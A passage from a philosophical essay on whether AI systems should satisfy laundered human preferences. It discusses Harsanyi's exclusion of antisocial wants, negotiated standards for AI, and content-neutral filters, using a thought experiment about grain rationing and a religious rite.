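Listening to arguments about what is good for his daughter does not distinguish the father from the believer, who may also listen to arguments about how to perform the rite. A better defense of the father is that his love benefits a real child. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, observes that parents who make great sacrifices do so mainly for their children's happiness and not their own. This is a good reason to respect the father's love, but it depends on what he wants, not on how firmly he wants it. Someone who uses it to accept his love and reject the believer's devotion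 has judged that a child's welfare matters more than a rite.

Openness to argument is still useful because it lets people correct their mistakes, but it also lets them make new ones. A clever priest could persuade an open-minded humanitarian to let people starve, whereas a stubborn humanitarian would go on feeding them.

In ordinary life, we don't try to cure the father of his love. We forbid him to take the other girl's meal.

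### Removing antisocial wants

In his chapter in Sen and Williams's collection, the economist John Harsanyi tries to judge people's preferences by their own standards as far as he can. He holds that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for her, and he corrects them only for factual errors, careless reasoning and strong emotion. He calls the corrected wants her true preferences.

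In later work, Harsanyi also excluded "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands constantly, or fashionable tastes that people have talked themselves into. Otherwise he deferred to the person's considered judgment. He cited Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly. The believer could say something similar about going hungry for the rite.

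But a sadist can be well informed and sincere. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, explains why this is a problem for utilitarians. If satisfaction is all that counts, they can't distinguish a starving man's satisfaction at being fed from his satisfaction at indulging his sadism. Harsanyi's solution was to exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are among a person's true preferences. He wrote that someone with such feelings still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

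The believer has no such feelings. We can look for malice by comparing outcomes that differ only in whether people eat. A malicious neighbor might rank KH above KF because he enjoys seeing others go hungry, but the believer ranks KF above KH. She sees hunger as a bad consequence of the rite, one she would gladly avoid.

To exclude the dogmatist, we would have to extend the rule to anyone who would let others suffer for an ideal. This would also exclude people who would ration food to resist an invasion or accept higher food prices to protect a forest. We could instead exclude every want that concerns other people's lives, but that would remove the humanitarian's wish for his neighbors to eat and parents' hopes for their children, along with the dogmatist's wish for her neighbors to give up their grain.

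Sen and Williams object that Harsanyi's exclusion has a simple moral motive, which no purely formal rule can capture. If antisocial preferences are those that oppose other people's preferences, they include many moral attitudes, among them Harsanyi's own objection to envy. A utilitarian who considers every other moral outlook confused could go further and discard any preference based on those outlooks. Harsanyi openly based the exclusion on a moral premise, goodwill toward other people, and he denied that reason alone could prove that anyone must have it. He also wanted a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate, but left it for another occasion.

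Even if we agree about which feelings to remove, we may not know what preferences remain. Sen and Williams mention the difficulty of keeping a consistent utility scale after taking malice out of a single set of preferences. Suppose a man gives KF 4 units, KH 10, DF 2 and DH 1. When there is no rite he would rather people ate, but during the rite he loves watching his rivals go hungry. If, without the malice, hunger bothered him as much during the rite as it does when there is no rite, KH would be worth 3 to him, and he would still prefer it to DF. If he also thought that hungry worshippers spoil the ceremony, KH might be worth 0, and he would prefer DF. We can't tell from his actual preferences which value is right, so whoever removes the malice has to decide.

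### Standards that people agree on

Tan and colleagues want each AI system to follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, instead of satisfying people's preferences, whether laundered or not. They want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate those standards. They expect many AI systems with different standards, rather than one powerful system that acts on the combined preferences of humanity.

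Suppose the community uses an AI system to manage its granary. The members agree that the system must report the stocks honestly, give every household a minimum ration and release grain for the rite only from what is left. The believer can still want the rite above everything else, but the system will refuse her if she asks for the rations for the rite during a famine. It will also refuse a humanitarian who asks for grain that the agreement reserves for the temple.

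But the community might not reach this agreement. If 95 of its 100 members were devout, they might want the rite's grain set aside first. To protect the other five, we could let anyone veto terms that would leave them hungry. Tan and colleagues favor agreement over adding up preferences partly because it respects people as individuals, which suggests some such protection. But the believer will say she can't accept terms that let the rite lapse. If we give the five a veto and refuse her one, we have judged that hunger is a better reason to object than sacrilege. Deciding who has a stake in the granary raises the same problem, since she may think the god has one.

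Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) build on this criticism of preferences in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024, and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. They also warn that researchers are replacing human judges with synthetic data and language models, which may leave people with fewer ways to contest the values in a system. This would defeat the purpose of negotiated standards, because a model might correctly predict what the hungry households would accept without giving them a chance to refuse.

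Smart and colleagues also report a more radical objection from the philosopher Marcus Arvan. He thinks it is impossible to reliably align language models with human values, partly because people will always disagree about morality. Negotiation avoids some of this difficulty, because people can agree on a rule for the granary without agreeing about the rite. Leibo and colleagues favor this kind of coexistence.

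A developer can also set standards without negotiating them. Anthropic did this in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which openly sets out an order of priorities and some firm rules.

### The case for ignoring content

All these additions let someone discard values that other people sincerely live by. Monks fast, hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, and some families choose religious communities that outsiders find bleak. A designer who disapproved of such lives could decide that the wish to fast would not survive vivid reflection, that a strict upbringing is indoctrination, or that devotion is a compulsion.

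Harsanyi set aside decisions that seem to result from rashness or strong excitement. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, argues that this correction makes Harsanyi's theory internally inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom.

A filter that ignores the content of preferences gives its designers less power. The believer and the humanitarian can both accept it without settling their argument about the rite. It also limits the harm designers can do when they are wrong about how people should live, and such mistakes could be very hard to undo once a powerful AI acts on them. Even a humanitarian who is certain the rite is worthless might not want the AI's builders to decide which ways of life are worthless. If he values the filter for this reason, he will think it is working properly when it keeps the believer's preferences.

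The people who would go hungry have more reason to worry, because a filter that is neutral on the rite leaves them dependent on how the AI later weighs everyone's wants. But keeping a want doesn't require giving it influence in proportion to its strength. Sen and Williams distinguish between saying that a thing matters only if someone wants it and saying that it matters as much as people want it. In their example, Mr. A doesn't want to read a certain book, and wants even more strongly that Ms. B not read it. We can count both wants but give more weight to the one about his own reading, because only that is up to him.

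Suppose the believer wants her neighbor's grain for the rite with a strength of 90, and he wants to keep it with a strength of 5. If the grain is his, he may keep it even though her desire is much stronger, and she may burn her own. This rule also depends on a value judgment, because someone has to decide what belongs to whom, and the believer may hold that all grain belongs to the god. But it doesn't require judging her doctrine. Another believer could defend the neighbor's right to his grain while thinking he is wrong to eat it.
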